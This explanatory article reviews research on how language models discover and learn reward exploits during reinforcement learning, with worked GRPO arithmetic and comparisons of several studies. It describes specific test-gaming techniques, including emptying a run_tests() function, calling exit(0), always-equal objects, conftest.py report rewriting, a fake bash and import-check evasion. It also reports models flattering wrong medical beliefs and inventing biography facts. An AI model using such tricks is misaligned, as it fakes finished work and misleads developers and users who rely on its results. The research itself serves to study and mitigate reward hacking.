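# How Language Models Discover Reward Exploits During Reinforcement Learning Training

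## What does it mean for a model to discover a reward exploit in training?

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task its developers meant the score to measure. Language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to write text. The model attempts problems, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to produce high-scoring kinds of attempts more often. Developers rely on this stage for mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically. These checks have flaws, and some models learn to write answers that pass them without solving the problem.

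Training software doesn't tell the model what flaws the grader has; it only strengthens or weakens what the model has already written. Before a model can learn to exploit a flaw, one of its thousands of attempts must trigger the flaw and earn reward. Researchers call this event discovery, but the word doesn't imply insight on the model's part. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), one of the models trained on flawed coding tasks often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. But a model can also discover an exploit by accident. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examined several graders, some of which accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer to a maths problem. If a model writes one by chance, training will still strengthen that behaviour.

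### From a problem to an update

A training step starts with a batch of problems. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each one. The attempts differ because the model writes in small pieces of text (tokens) and draws each one at random from probabilities that its parameters determine. The grader then scores every rollout. For code it usually runs tests, and for mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference. When no simple rule works, developers use a second language model as the judge. The score is the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The software then changes the parameters slightly, so that the token choices in the better rollouts become more probable and those in the worse rollouts less probable. The next step repeats this process with the changed model.

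Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps with 32 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, for a total of 256 rollouts per step and 76,800 per run. This is small by industrial standards but typical of experiments in this field.

### One loophole and one exploit

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built an environment that shows all the parts. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), programming puzzles from the LeetCode site. Each prompt mentions that the grader will evaluate the solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`. The grader's own `run_tests()` holds the test cases. But the model's code can define a function too, and in Python a later definition replaces an earlier one of the same name. An answer to a puzzle about finding the median of two sorted lists might therefore look like this:

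```python
class Solution:
    def findMedianSortedArrays(self, nums1, nums2):
        return 0.0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The grader calls `run_tests()`, but the model's empty version runs, so no test fails and the grader gives the reward for a correct solution. The loophole is the flaw in the grader that lets submitted code replace the tests. It exists before the model writes anything. The exploit is the answer above, model output that earns reward through the loophole without doing the task. An answer that redefines `run_tests()` and also solves the puzzle is not an exploit in this sense, and Wong and colleagues count such answers separately.

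The grader marks an exploit as correct, so experimenters need a second measure to detect it. Wong and colleagues run every answer against the full set of LeetCode tests, which the model's code cannot reach, and record an exploit when the answer passes only its own version of the tests. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, distinguish more generally between the proxy reward, which training optimises, and the true reward, which is often unavailable. In one of their environments, the grader accepts any negative number as the answer to a maths problem, so they re-score the answers with that rule removed. In another, the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, so they swap in a wrong ID and check whether the model now fails.

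The hidden measure need not be perfect, but experimenters have to check it. Lyu and colleagues use a language-model judge as the grader. Their hidden measure is a rule that compares the model's final answer with the reference. The rule agreed with a blind human audit on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. The hidden measure never feeds into the update, because it would then be part of the grader and the loophole would close.

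### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well a rollout should score. GRPO drops that model and compares each rollout's score with those of other rollouts from the same prompt.

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same problem, and the grader scores each one.
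2. The software computes the group's average reward and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread.
3. It subtracts the average from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. It gives every token in a rollout that same advantage, then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

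In the last step, a clipping rule limits how much an update can gain from moving a token's probability far from its old value, and an optional KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, usually its starting state.

In step 4, GRPO credits every line of an answer for the reward, regardless of which lines earned it. If a correct solution happens to redefine `run_tests()`, training reinforces both the solution and the redefinition.

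With rewards of 1 and 0 the advantage has a simple formula. Take a group of 8 in which a share q earns reward. The average is q, so a successful rollout lies 1 − q above it. The standard deviation, in the usual sample version that divides by 7 instead of 8, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the advantage of a successful rollout:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If one rollout in eight succeeds, q is 1/8 and the advantage is √(49/8), or about 2.5. If six succeed, q is 3/4 and the advantage is √(7/24), or about 0.5. The same reward of 1 therefore reinforces the lone success nearly five times as strongly as it reinforces each of the six.

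| Successes in a group of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

(Some authors use the population standard deviation, which divides by 8. Their advantages come out about 7% larger and nothing else changes.)

The top and bottom rows matter most for discovery. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. If the model succeeds on a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, about 66% of groups of eight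 are silent. Bay and Yearick report a silent share of 44% for groups of eight across the 215,608 problems of a real mathematics dataset.

They also prove an identity for groups that contain both successes and failures. The update from such a group equals the (population) standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the successes and the average direction that favours the failures. The group's total push is therefore greatest at an even split, even though a single success gets its largest individual push when it is the only one. The direction of the push matters more here. If seven honest attempts fail and one exploit passes, the update points towards the exploit and away from the honest failures, just as it would point towards a brilliant solution that was the only success.

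### The exploration bottleneck

Training can strengthen an exploit only after the model has sampled it and been rewarded for it, a limit called the exploration bottleneck. If no rollout in a run ever redefines `run_tests()`, no group contains a reward for doing so, and the updates are the same as if the loophole were closed. Sampling the exploit is not enough, because a judge that accepts some bad answers only part of the time may reject it, and the update then pushes the model away from it. Lyu and colleagues use the term "exposure" for how often an exploit is both sampled and rewarded at the start of training.

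A training run may never produce a rare exploit. If a model produces some exploit once in a million rollouts on average, and that rate stays constant during training, about 93% of runs of 76,800 rollouts would never produce it. At a rate of one in ten thousand, nearly every run would produce it several times.

The bottleneck is not quite absolute, because training on one behaviour can shift others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, allow for this in a simulator of training. For each problem the simulator holds three probabilities: that a rollout is correct, that it is an exploit, and that it is anything else. It draws a group of rollouts from these probabilities, then updates them. In simplified form the rule is

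new probability ∝ α × old probability + β

where Deng and colleagues fit α and β to real training runs, and both depend on what the simulator has just drawn. The α term is the bottleneck in miniature, since multiplying zero by any number leaves zero. The β term lets a behaviour rise on a problem where the model has never shown it, for instance because the same behaviour earned reward on another problem.

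There is direct evidence of such leakage. In some of their runs, Wong and colleagues removed every true exploit from the updates, so that training could never reinforce one. Exploits still rose to 0.9% of the trained models' outputs. The updates still included answers that redefined the test function and also solved the puzzle, so training reinforced a behaviour close to the exploit, and those answers kept becoming more common. The bottleneck therefore holds for the behaviour that an exploit depends on, and experimenters who watch only for finished exploits can miss the point at which that behaviour began.

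Discovery is also different from takeover, since a first rewarded exploit may be lost among thousands of other rollouts. Studies usually report the onset, the step at which exploits have visibly taken hold, but they define it differently. Deng and colleagues require half of all rollouts to be exploits. Wong and colleagues use the step at which exploits outnumber correct answers. Lyu and colleagues require only a rise of five percentage points over the starting rate at two consecutive evaluations. Onset steps are therefore not comparable across these studies.

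### How much help the model gets

An experimenter who plants a loophole and waits may wait for nothing. Many experiments therefore give the model some help, and the amount varies enormously. From least to most, roughly:

1. Nothing. Yudelson and Ivanov never tell their models that the exploits exist, although they do arrange the training tasks in a sequence that encourages exploration.
2. The vulnerable part is visible in the prompt. Wong and colleagues name the function `run_tests()` and stop there. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, from a non-profit research group, describes hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.
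3. The prompt describes the exploit. In one variant, Wong and colleagues add a sentence explaining that a function called `run_tests()` in the answer will overwrite the grader's.
4. The prompt asks the model to look for exploits. EleutherAI tried this as well, but judged it too unlike the way anyone would train a real coding model.
5. Experimenters train the knowledge in beforehand, through synthetic document fine-tuning: the model reads invented articles that describe the exploits and then starts reinforcement learning. The AI company Anthropic did this, and so did the UK AI Security Institute in a reproduction, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). One of the Institute's planted exploits is a command that ends the program with the code for success before any test has run.
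6. Fine-tuning includes examples of the exploit itself. Lyu and colleagues replaced between 0.3% and 4% of their fine-tuning examples with each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, and kept an unseeded control for comparison.

The order is only approximate because there are two kinds of help. Describing an exploit gives the model knowledge, whereas asking it to look for exploits only makes trying one a way of following instructions. A model that exploits the grader after being asked to may simply be obedient, and Wong and colleagues chose their bare prompt partly to rule out this ambiguity. Experiments that give the model a lot of help are useful for studying what happens after discovery, but poorly suited to testing whether the model would have discovered the exploit without that help.

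### Why experimenters plant the loopholes

Real training environments already have plenty of accidental loopholes, but experimenters plant their own so that they can count exploits. Nobody can say how many rollouts exploited an unknown flaw, or when the first one did. With a planted flaw, the experimenter can write a detector for the exploit, run the hidden measure alongside the grader, and train an otherwise identical model with the loophole closed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a minimal version, in which the model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the test program, and whether the tests pass is recorded separately from whether the mathematics is right.

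*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a less realistic setup, in which the model has permission to edit the files that grade it. The paper concedes that it would be simpler to withhold that permission in a production system.

The counts are also only as accurate as the detectors. EleutherAI built 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader, plus one secure grader, and measured hacking by the gap between the flawed and secure scores. Part of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests. Yudelson and Ivanov had the opposite problem. They designed one environment so that no single trick would work everywhere, but one of their models learned to replace the system's command interpreter with a dummy that always reports success.

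## Do open models find planted loopholes without being told about them?

Open models sometimes find planted loopholes without being told about them. Qwen3-4B, the small model from the `run_tests()` example, learned to overwrite its tests in every run that *Steering RL Training* reports without countermeasures. Larger models from the same Qwen family barely learned to exploit anything in EleutherAI's environments. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two much larger models, which found many exploits, including unplanned ones. None of these groups described the exploits to their models in the main runs, but their experiments differed in almost every other way, so their conflicting results are hard to interpret.

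### One loophole and a named function

The `run_tests()` environment is meant to contain an exploit that the model almost never produces before training, so that any later increase in its use would come from the training. It also avoids the wrong hints and contradictory tests of some earlier studies, because a model that follows a bad instruction may simply be confused about what the user wants.

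They started from medium and hard LeetCode problems and removed those that Qwen3-4B solved in all of 16 attempts. This left 992 training problems, on which about 20% of the model's answers were correct. Each of the 200 training steps used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. The model answered without writing out any reasoning first. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for being valid code.

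Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a longer version of the same work, sort the answers into five outcomes:

| Outcome | Redefines the test function | Passes the real tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes | 3.5 |
| Correct with an overwrite | yes | yes | 3.5 |
| Exploit | yes | no | 3.5 |
| Failed attempt (fails even its own tests) | yes | no | 0.5 |
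| Incorrect | no | no | 0.5 |

Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, or about one answer every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. Within 80 to 100 training steps, exploits outnumbered correct answers in every run without countermeasures. After training, 79% of the model's answers on the test problems were exploits, 14% were correct but still redefined the test function, and about 7% left the tests unchanged.

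Two checks support the claim that the model learned this from the reward. In the final evaluation, the experimenters replaced `run_tests()` with similar names such as `verify_answer`, so the model must have learned to redefine whatever function the prompt named. A model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed stayed at about 0%. The original runs used only three random seeds, but Wong and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ten seeds and 400 steps, and again every run on the standard problems ended in exploitation.

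### Did the model know what it was doing?

Some of the exploits are hard to mistake for honest work, such as a test function that contains only `pass`. Others look like carelessness. The model printed the results of its test cases without checking them, or tested only the easy examples from the problem statement. Sometimes it wrote test cases with wrong expected values that happened to match its own wrong solution. An honest but lazy answer could contain any of these flaws and would earn full reward under this grader.

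Wong and colleagues collected some evidence on this for another purpose. They used a language model to score exploits from around the time of onset against a list of textual features. In runs without countermeasures, 37% of the exploits included a remark about the test function, such as that it was optional or only a skeleton, and about 42% included a comment admitting that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient. In runs with the loophole closed, the same features appeared in 0.5% and 7% of answers. Many early exploits therefore looked like placeholders, which is more consistent with a model writing a stub and being rewarded for it than with a model setting out to cheat. But comments are weak evidence of why a model wrote something, and *Steering RL Training* leaves open whether the model misunderstands its own code or misdescribes it.

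The experimenters also varied the prompt to test whether the model was confused about the function's purpose. One version explained that `run_tests()` checks the cases with assert statements and raises an error if any fail. Another described the loophole explicitly. Qwen3-4B still learned to exploit the loophole within 200 steps in both, but its final exploit rate was only about 21% in the version that explained the assert statements. Confusion could therefore account for part of the original result, since a model that knows what a test function should do is less likely to write a useless one by accident. However, they ran each variant only once, so the low rate could also be due to the model happening to start exploiting the loophole late in that run.

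The experimenters also tried two loopholes in which the starter code contained the test function with ten real test cases and the model could edit it. The model exploited both. These loopholes are less useful for studying discovery, because the untrained model already tampered with the function at a measurable rate and the model sometimes left the function out. The experimenters couldn't classify responses without the function, so they had to add a separate reward for including it.

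Every prompt in these variants either named or displayed the test function, so the experiments can't show whether Qwen3-4B would have found the exploit without that clue.

### Why attempts grew after the exploits were gone

Exploits still rose to 0.9% in the first runs where the experimenters filtered every successful exploit out of the updates. In the longer experiment, exploitation broke out in four of ten seeds, although the filter worked perfectly.

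The table of outcomes shows how. Suppose that out of 16 rollouts on a problem, 12 are incorrect, two are correct, one is correct with an overwrite and one is an exploit. The filter drops the exploit. Of the remaining 15 rollouts, the three correct ones earn 3.5 points each and the 12 incorrect ones earn 0.5, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.9 and each incorrect one gets about −0.5. In the correct rollout with an overwrite, that advantage also applies to the lines that redefine the test function.

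As this repeats over many steps, the model comes to redefine the function routinely. It then does so even on problems it can't solve, where redefining the function is an exploit. The filter removes those rollouts too, which keeps them from being reinforced, but nothing discourages the habit.

If the software instead penalizes each exploit by 3 points, the exploit earns the same reward as an incorrect answer and gets a negative advantage, so the update makes the model less likely to redefine the function. In the three original runs with that penalty and a perfect detector, the exploit rate stayed near zero.

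This makes the `run_tests()` loophole easier to find than its starting rate suggests, because redefining a test function earns full reward whether or not the solution is right, and is harmless when it is right. Many other exploits have no harmless form. For example, a model that calls `exit(0)` before the tests run usually does so instead of solving the problem.

### Exploits that need no discovery

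The conference versions of this work added tasks outside programming. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced a medical-advice environment, and Wong and colleagues added one in which the model writes short biographies.

The medical environment uses patients' questions from an online forum, with a physician's answer as the reference. Each question ends with a leading suggestion, such as that smoking might strengthen the gums, and half of the suggestions are wrong. A judge model gives an answer 1 point if it agrees with the physician and half a point if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The exploit is to agree with a patient's mistaken suggestion.

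The experimenters point out that agreeing with every suggestion is a worse strategy than being right. But they had picked difficult questions, and the untrained Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of them correctly. Endorsing every suggestion would have earned it about 0.75 points per question on average, since half of the suggestions were correct. After training, it endorsed wrong suggestions about 22 percentage points more often than a model trained without the loophole. It also began to write phrases like "You're absolutely right" more often, though the judge didn't reward them directly.

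In the biography environment, the reward is the sum of scores for accuracy, detail and writing quality. Detail counts the checkable claims in the text, up to 15, and accuracy is the share of those claims that the subject's Wikipedia entry supports. The experimenters created the loophole by doubling the weight on detail, without changing the prompts.

| Score (0 to 1) | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with detail doubled |
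|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Writing quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The detail scores correspond to four or five claims per biography before training and over 14 afterwards. The model padded its paragraphs with invented dates, places and awards. The checker had access only to the opening of the Wikipedia entry, so it marked some true claims as unsupported, but this affects all three columns. Exploits became established so much sooner than in the coding environment that the experimenters stopped these runs at 200 steps.

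The exploits in both environments are easy to discover. Before training, Qwen3-4B already agreed with some mistaken patients, and its biographies varied in how many claims they made. In a group of 16 biographies, some are bound to contain more claims than others, so the update can favour padding from the first step. The exploit rate then climbs gradually. Overwriting a test function, by contrast, is a distinct act that the untrained model performs about once in 1,100 answers. These environments therefore show that a model readily drifts towards what a badly weighted reward favours, but they provide little evidence about whether it would find a loophole that requires it to do something unusual.

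### Twenty-six exploits and hardly any learning

EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, has about 750 coding problems with the 26 kinds of exploit mentioned in the previous section. In one of the easy ones, the grader passes any answer that contains a particular string in a comment. In one of the harder ones, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives to the submitted code. The code can change those inputs to a case with a known answer, and the grader will then use that answer as the expected output.

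The group mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters because they were fairly strong at coding and fit the budget. Llama models were much worse at finding exploits, even when prompted to look for them.

The Qwen models learned to exploit the graders very slowly or not at all. EleutherAI tried runs with a single answer per problem and runs in which the model could try again after feedback on its first answer. It also varied the mix of exploit types and the training settings. In the one run it shows, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and not all of that gap came from exploitation.

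The models exploited the loopholes more often when the prompt asked them to look for exploits. They were therefore able to carry out at least some of the exploits, and the hints in the problem texts contained enough information to do so. They rarely used that information without being asked.

EleutherAI could only do runs of limited length, so its djinn runs may have ended before the exploits took hold. In the `run_tests()` environment, Qwen3-4B showed no apparent exploits for its first several dozen steps. The many variations make this explanation less likely, but they don't rule it out. People working with djinn have since tried teaching a model about the exploits directly. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a modified Qwen3-8B, on nearly 3,000 invented documents about djinn's exploits, alongside a larger public collection.

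### Two large models and a long list of tricks

Yudelson and Ivanov trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. They adapted some existing coding environments and built others to make the exploits as diverse as possible. In SWE-Fixer, one of the adapted environments, the model repairs software. In the Synthetic Environment, the problems use many different methods to test answers.

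They used no KL penalty. Besides following a curriculum, the sequence of tasks meant to encourage exploration, they changed the mix of environments during training because the models mastered some sooner than others. By their account the two models "more or less explored into the first reward hacks pretty easily". The exploits included:

- overwriting the test code, or the data that the tests read;
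- finding the expected output in the files and returning it, sometimes after working out which test was running;
- calling `exit(0)`, which ends the program with the code for success;
- changing the test framework's settings so that it skips every test;
- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything;
- placing a fake `numpy.py` file where Python would load it in place of the real library;
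- computing the answers before the timer starts;
- importing the library that the task asked the model to reimplement.

When a task asked for a compression algorithm, one trick was to save the data uncompressed in a file and return a short string. The decompressor then ignored the string and read the file.

The most drastic exploit was replacing the command interpreter, `bash`. The only thing the tests in the Synthetic Environment had in common was that each was a command that ended with exit code 0 if the answer passed. GPT-OSS-120b's dummy `bash` always ended with code 0, so every test passed whatever it was meant to check. Yudelson and Ivanov report that both models found some universal exploit of this kind. It didn't become the dominant exploit in either model, though they think it might have with longer training.

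The two models also cheated differently. GPT-OSS-120b mostly overwrote tests or read out the expected outputs. In most rollouts where it cheated, it first considered how to solve the problem, then wrote that it could cheat and reasoned at length about how. Sometimes it made an honest attempt first and cheated when that failed. Kimi usually hardcoded the expected outputs into its answer. It never wrote that it was going to cheat, although one of its answers assembled the word "importlib" from two halves to get past a check for forbidden imports.

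Kimi never found the exploit in SWE-Fixer, which was to alter the test settings so that no tests ran. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this was because Kimi started out with a lower propensity to exploit and because they had more trouble finding training settings that suited it. Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS-120b began to produce random tokens in a small fraction of rollouts. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run, but warn that the same fault may have affected earlier stages less visibly. They share the environments only on request, so outside researchers can't easily check how much the curriculum mattered.

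### Why the results differ

| | Wong and colleagues (coding) | EleutherAI | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3 8B and 14B | GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5 |
| Loopholes | one, on every problem | 26 types, each on its own problems | many, some shared across problems |
| Clue in the prompt | name of the test function | disguised hints | no description of the exploits |
| Form of the task | one answer, no reasoning | one answer, or a retry after feedback | several steps in a working system |
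| Order of tasks | random | several mixes | curriculum |
| Exploits learned | yes, in every run | slowly or not at all | yes, except Kimi on SWE-Fixer |

Much of djinn's difficulty probably comes from splitting the reward among 26 exploit types, since an exploit that works on one type of grader fails on most of the others. If the types were spread evenly, each would cover about 29 of the 750 problems, or 4%. When Qwen3-4B stumbled on the `run_tests()` trick, it could earn reward by repeating it on any of the 992 training problems. A Qwen model that stumbled on a djinn exploit would usually have to wait for another problem of the same type to earn reward with it again.

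Yudelson and Ivanov also aimed for diversity, so their results seem to contradict this. But several of their models' exploits work on many problems. An object that is equal to anything passes any test that compares it with the expected answer, and a fake `bash` passes every test in the Synthetic Environment. The number of exploits may therefore matter less than the share of problems on which the same exploit earns reward. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploit types without success, which is some evidence against the explanation, but not much if the mix still contained many types.

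The function name in the prompt might matter even more than intended. Programmers often finish a solution with a small function that tests it, and models trained on their code do the same. This is usually harmless, but in the `run_tests()` environment the test function replaces the grader if it has that exact name, which the prompt supplies. A model can therefore exploit the loophole without understanding it. Djinn's hints contain more information, but the model has to work out an exploit from something like a log message and then decide to use it. Even the simplest djinn exploit, inserting a given string in a comment, is trivial for a model that knows the string but practically impossible to do by chance.

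EleutherAI's own explanation is the model family, as it suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a tendency to exploit from one coding problem to another. After fine-tuning on examples of other exploits, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25% of problems with unfamiliar loopholes without being asked to, while Qwen3-32B stayed below 5%. This agrees with Yudelson and Ivanov's success with GPT-OSS-120b. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), in which another group trained GPT-OSS-20B on a subset of their environments, also reports that the model often exploits one set of simple tasks before any such training.

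Model family can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen model tested, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit its grader in every run. EleutherAI had tried Qwen3-4B in its fine-tuning experiments and dropped it because it failed to find many kinds of exploit. These findings could both hold if family matters mainly when a model has to generalize from one exploit to another, which Djinn requires and the `run_tests()` environment doesn't. It is also unclear what family represents, but it could be the data a developer used in earlier training, since *Countdown-Code* found that 1% of exploit examples in fine-tuning data were enough for exploits to return during reinforcement learning.

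The closest comparison between models in the same environments is between Kimi and GPT-OSS-120b. Kimi had a lower starting propensity and missed an exploit that GPT-OSS-120b found, which is consistent with the starting rate determining what gets discovered. However, the models were trained with different settings, so the comparison can't establish that the starting rate caused the difference.

A curriculum isn't necessary, since Qwen3-4B found exploits without one, but it could still help with harder exploits. A model that first learns to exploit an easy environment may produce more exploits of every kind, which would give it more chances to find a difficult one. Yudelson and Ivanov don't report a run without their curriculum, so its contribution is unknown. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits, but that doesn't test the effect of ordering them from easy to hard.

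The form of the task deserves more attention than it gets. Yudelson and Ivanov's models worked in a system where they could open files and read the tests, so they could inspect the grader without a hint and try several exploits in a single rollout before submitting. The same access exposes loopholes that nobody planted. *Maco-RL* (2026), for instance, reports that its models copied the official fix for a bug from the project's Git history. By contrast, Qwen3-4B had one answer and could not see the test code, and EleutherAI's multi-turn runs gave feedback on a first attempt, which is less information than a file system provides.

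No controlled comparison isolates any of these factors. Wong and colleagues changed the prompt but always left the function visible, and EleutherAI changed the exploit mix but used only Qwen models for reinforcement learning. Some of the missing experiments look easy to run, such as removing the function name from the `run_tests()` prompt or training Qwen3-8B on a single djinn loophole at a time. EleutherAI planned to train GPT-OSS-20B on djinn next, which would keep the loopholes the same and change the model family.

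## What changes when the model is told about the exploit or already knows it?

Experimenters can describe an exploit in the prompt or train the model beforehand on text that contains it. With either method, the model usually starts using the exploit sooner than if it had to find it by chance. But some models that can name an exploit in conversation hardly ever use it on a real problem, so reinforcement learning has almost no uses of it to strengthen.

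### Two ways to supply an exploit

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used both methods in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained Claude on programming environments from its real training. In some runs, they described the exploits in the prompt. In others, they used synthetic document fine-tuning on a model that had only learned to predict text, and they varied how much ordinary text they mixed in with the documents.

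The environments were open to three exploits:

- The submitted code returns an object that counts as equal to anything, because its `__eq__` method, which Python calls to compare two values, always returns `True`.
- The code calls `sys.exit(0)`, the early exit that an earlier section described.
- The answer includes a file named `conftest.py`, which the test framework loads automatically, and code in that file changes each test's recorded outcome to "passed".

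Each of these works unchanged on every problem, so a model that has memorized a few lines can paste them into any answer without reading the question. They are also hard to find by accident, because although programmers often leave test functions empty, hardly anyone answers a programming puzzle with a file that falsifies the test report.

That may be why Anthropic supplied the knowledge. Yudelson and Ivanov, who discussed their own project with MacDiarmid, write that the company "reportedly" had a very hard time getting Claude to find exploits without one of these two aids. This account is secondhand, and their own two models needed no such help. Using documents is also arguably realistic, because models learn from internet text, which includes papers and blog posts about reward hacking. The study mainly examined what happened after the models learned the exploits. Those Claude models went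 on to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated tests, but later studies of open models found these effects only inconsistently or not at all.

### Exploits described and forbidden

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's training, so researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute rebuilt it from publicly available components in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, because the developer publishes a copy from every stage of their training. They added OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b as more capable models. The tasks were competitive programming problems with the same three exploits. The researchers trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the reward for passing the tests was four times the reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format.

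In the first set of runs, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the problem) described the exploits in detail and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway at most settings of the KL penalty. GPT-OSS-120b did so least reliably, and the researchers say they couldn't get it to exploit consistently. One Olmo 32B run learned to use the exploits and later stopped.

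The models learned the exploit that the prompt forbade because the prohibition did not affect the reward. Forbidding an exploit can make it rarer, but each use still earns full reward, so each update makes the next use a little more likely. The prompt also describes the exploit, which a model without that prompt would have to discover by itself.

The KL penalty made less difference than one might expect, given that it is largest for behaviour that was rare at the start. Suppose a model makes a single yes-or-no choice about exploiting. Moving from 0.1% yes to 50% yes adds about 2.8 units of divergence, more than ten times the 0.2 or so added by moving from 20% to 50%. But at a penalty weight of 0.02, 2.8 units come to less than 0.06, which is small beside the advantage of about 2.5 that a lone success receives in a group of eight. The real penalty applies token by token, so this is only a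 rough guide, but it suggests that a weak penalty should delay exploits without preventing them. The Institute found something like this when it varied the weight from 0 to 0.1 on Olmo 32B, where lower weights led to exploits sooner.

With the penalty, the Olmo models often reasoned at length about solving the problem and then submitted the exploit, whereas without it they were more likely to mention the exploit in their reasoning. The researchers compared only a few runs and make no firm claim about the cause. But in some of these runs the exploit took over with little trace in the reasoning, so searching a model's reasoning for suspicious words may be an unreliable way to date discovery.

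### Exploits learned from documents

For the document route, the Institute generated about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts describing the three exploits. It trained the models on two passes through these documents, about 150 million tokens in all, and then briefly on 100,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. During reinforcement learning, the prompt did not mention the exploits. The Institute used no KL penalty and ran each model twice with different random seeds.

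Both Olmo models learned the exploits in both runs. Neither GPT-OSS model learned them in either.

Because of a configuration error, the researchers also ran the document-trained models with the prompt that described the exploits, and this time all four models learned them.

| Model | Described and forbidden in the prompt | Documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | learned | learned | learned |
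| Olmo 3 32B | learned (one run lost it later) | learned | learned |
| GPT-OSS-20b | learned | not learned | learned |
| GPT-OSS-120b | learned, but not consistently | not learned | learned |

The split may be due to when the documents were introduced. For Olmo, the researchers could start from a copy that had not yet gone through its developer's later training. OpenAI has published only the finished GPT-OSS models, so the researchers had to introduce the documents after OpenAI's own training had already shaped the models' behavior. Differences in ability may also explain the split. A stronger model solves more problems honestly, so training favors a rare exploit less, because correct answers earn the same reward.

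The GPT-OSS-120b that Yudelson and Ivanov trained found many exploits without documents or descriptions, so the split can't mean that GPT-OSS is generally reluctant to exploit graders. For this model, reading about exploits was neither necessary nor sufficient, and the environment seems to have mattered more.

The Institute's control runs used the same training with the exploits disabled. They show what the models do when exploits earn no reward, but they don't isolate the effect of the documents. A control for that would use the same Olmo pipeline with the exploits enabled and 70,000 documents about something else.

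### Knowing an exploit and using it

Before any reinforcement learning, the Institute ran two tests on its document-trained models. In one, researchers asked general questions about reward hacking and counted how often the model mentioned one of the three exploits. Models trained on the documents did so in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for models not trained on them.

The other test used programming problems on which the exploits worked, with prompts that gave varying amounts of help. When the prompt didn't describe the exploits, models that hadn't been trained on the documents never used the exploits. Models trained on the documents used them extremely rarely, and most needed some encouragement to use them more often. So the documents had taught the models about the exploits but given them very little propensity to use them.

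It helps to write the propensity as a product:

propensity = chance that the exploit comes to mind × chance that the model then tries it × chance that the attempt works

This formula, which is not the Institute's, shows why the two tests can disagree so much. The conversation test measures something close to the first factor, in a setting that brings the subject up. An ordinary programming problem contains no such cue, so the model may not recall the exploit. A low exploit rate on these problems could mean either that the model didn't recall the exploit or that it recalled the exploit and refused to use it.

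The same product helps explain why prompted tests and reinforcement learning gave opposite results. When the prompt described the exploits, the document-trained Olmo models used them no more than models without the documents, while the document-trained GPT-OSS models used them more. In reinforcement learning, Olmo learned from the documents and GPT-OSS didn't. A prompt that describes an exploit already brings it to mind, so that test can't measure how much the documents help a model recall it unaided, as it had to in the reinforcement learning runs. The difference between Olmo and GPT-OSS may lie in rates too low for a test of ordinary size to tell apart.

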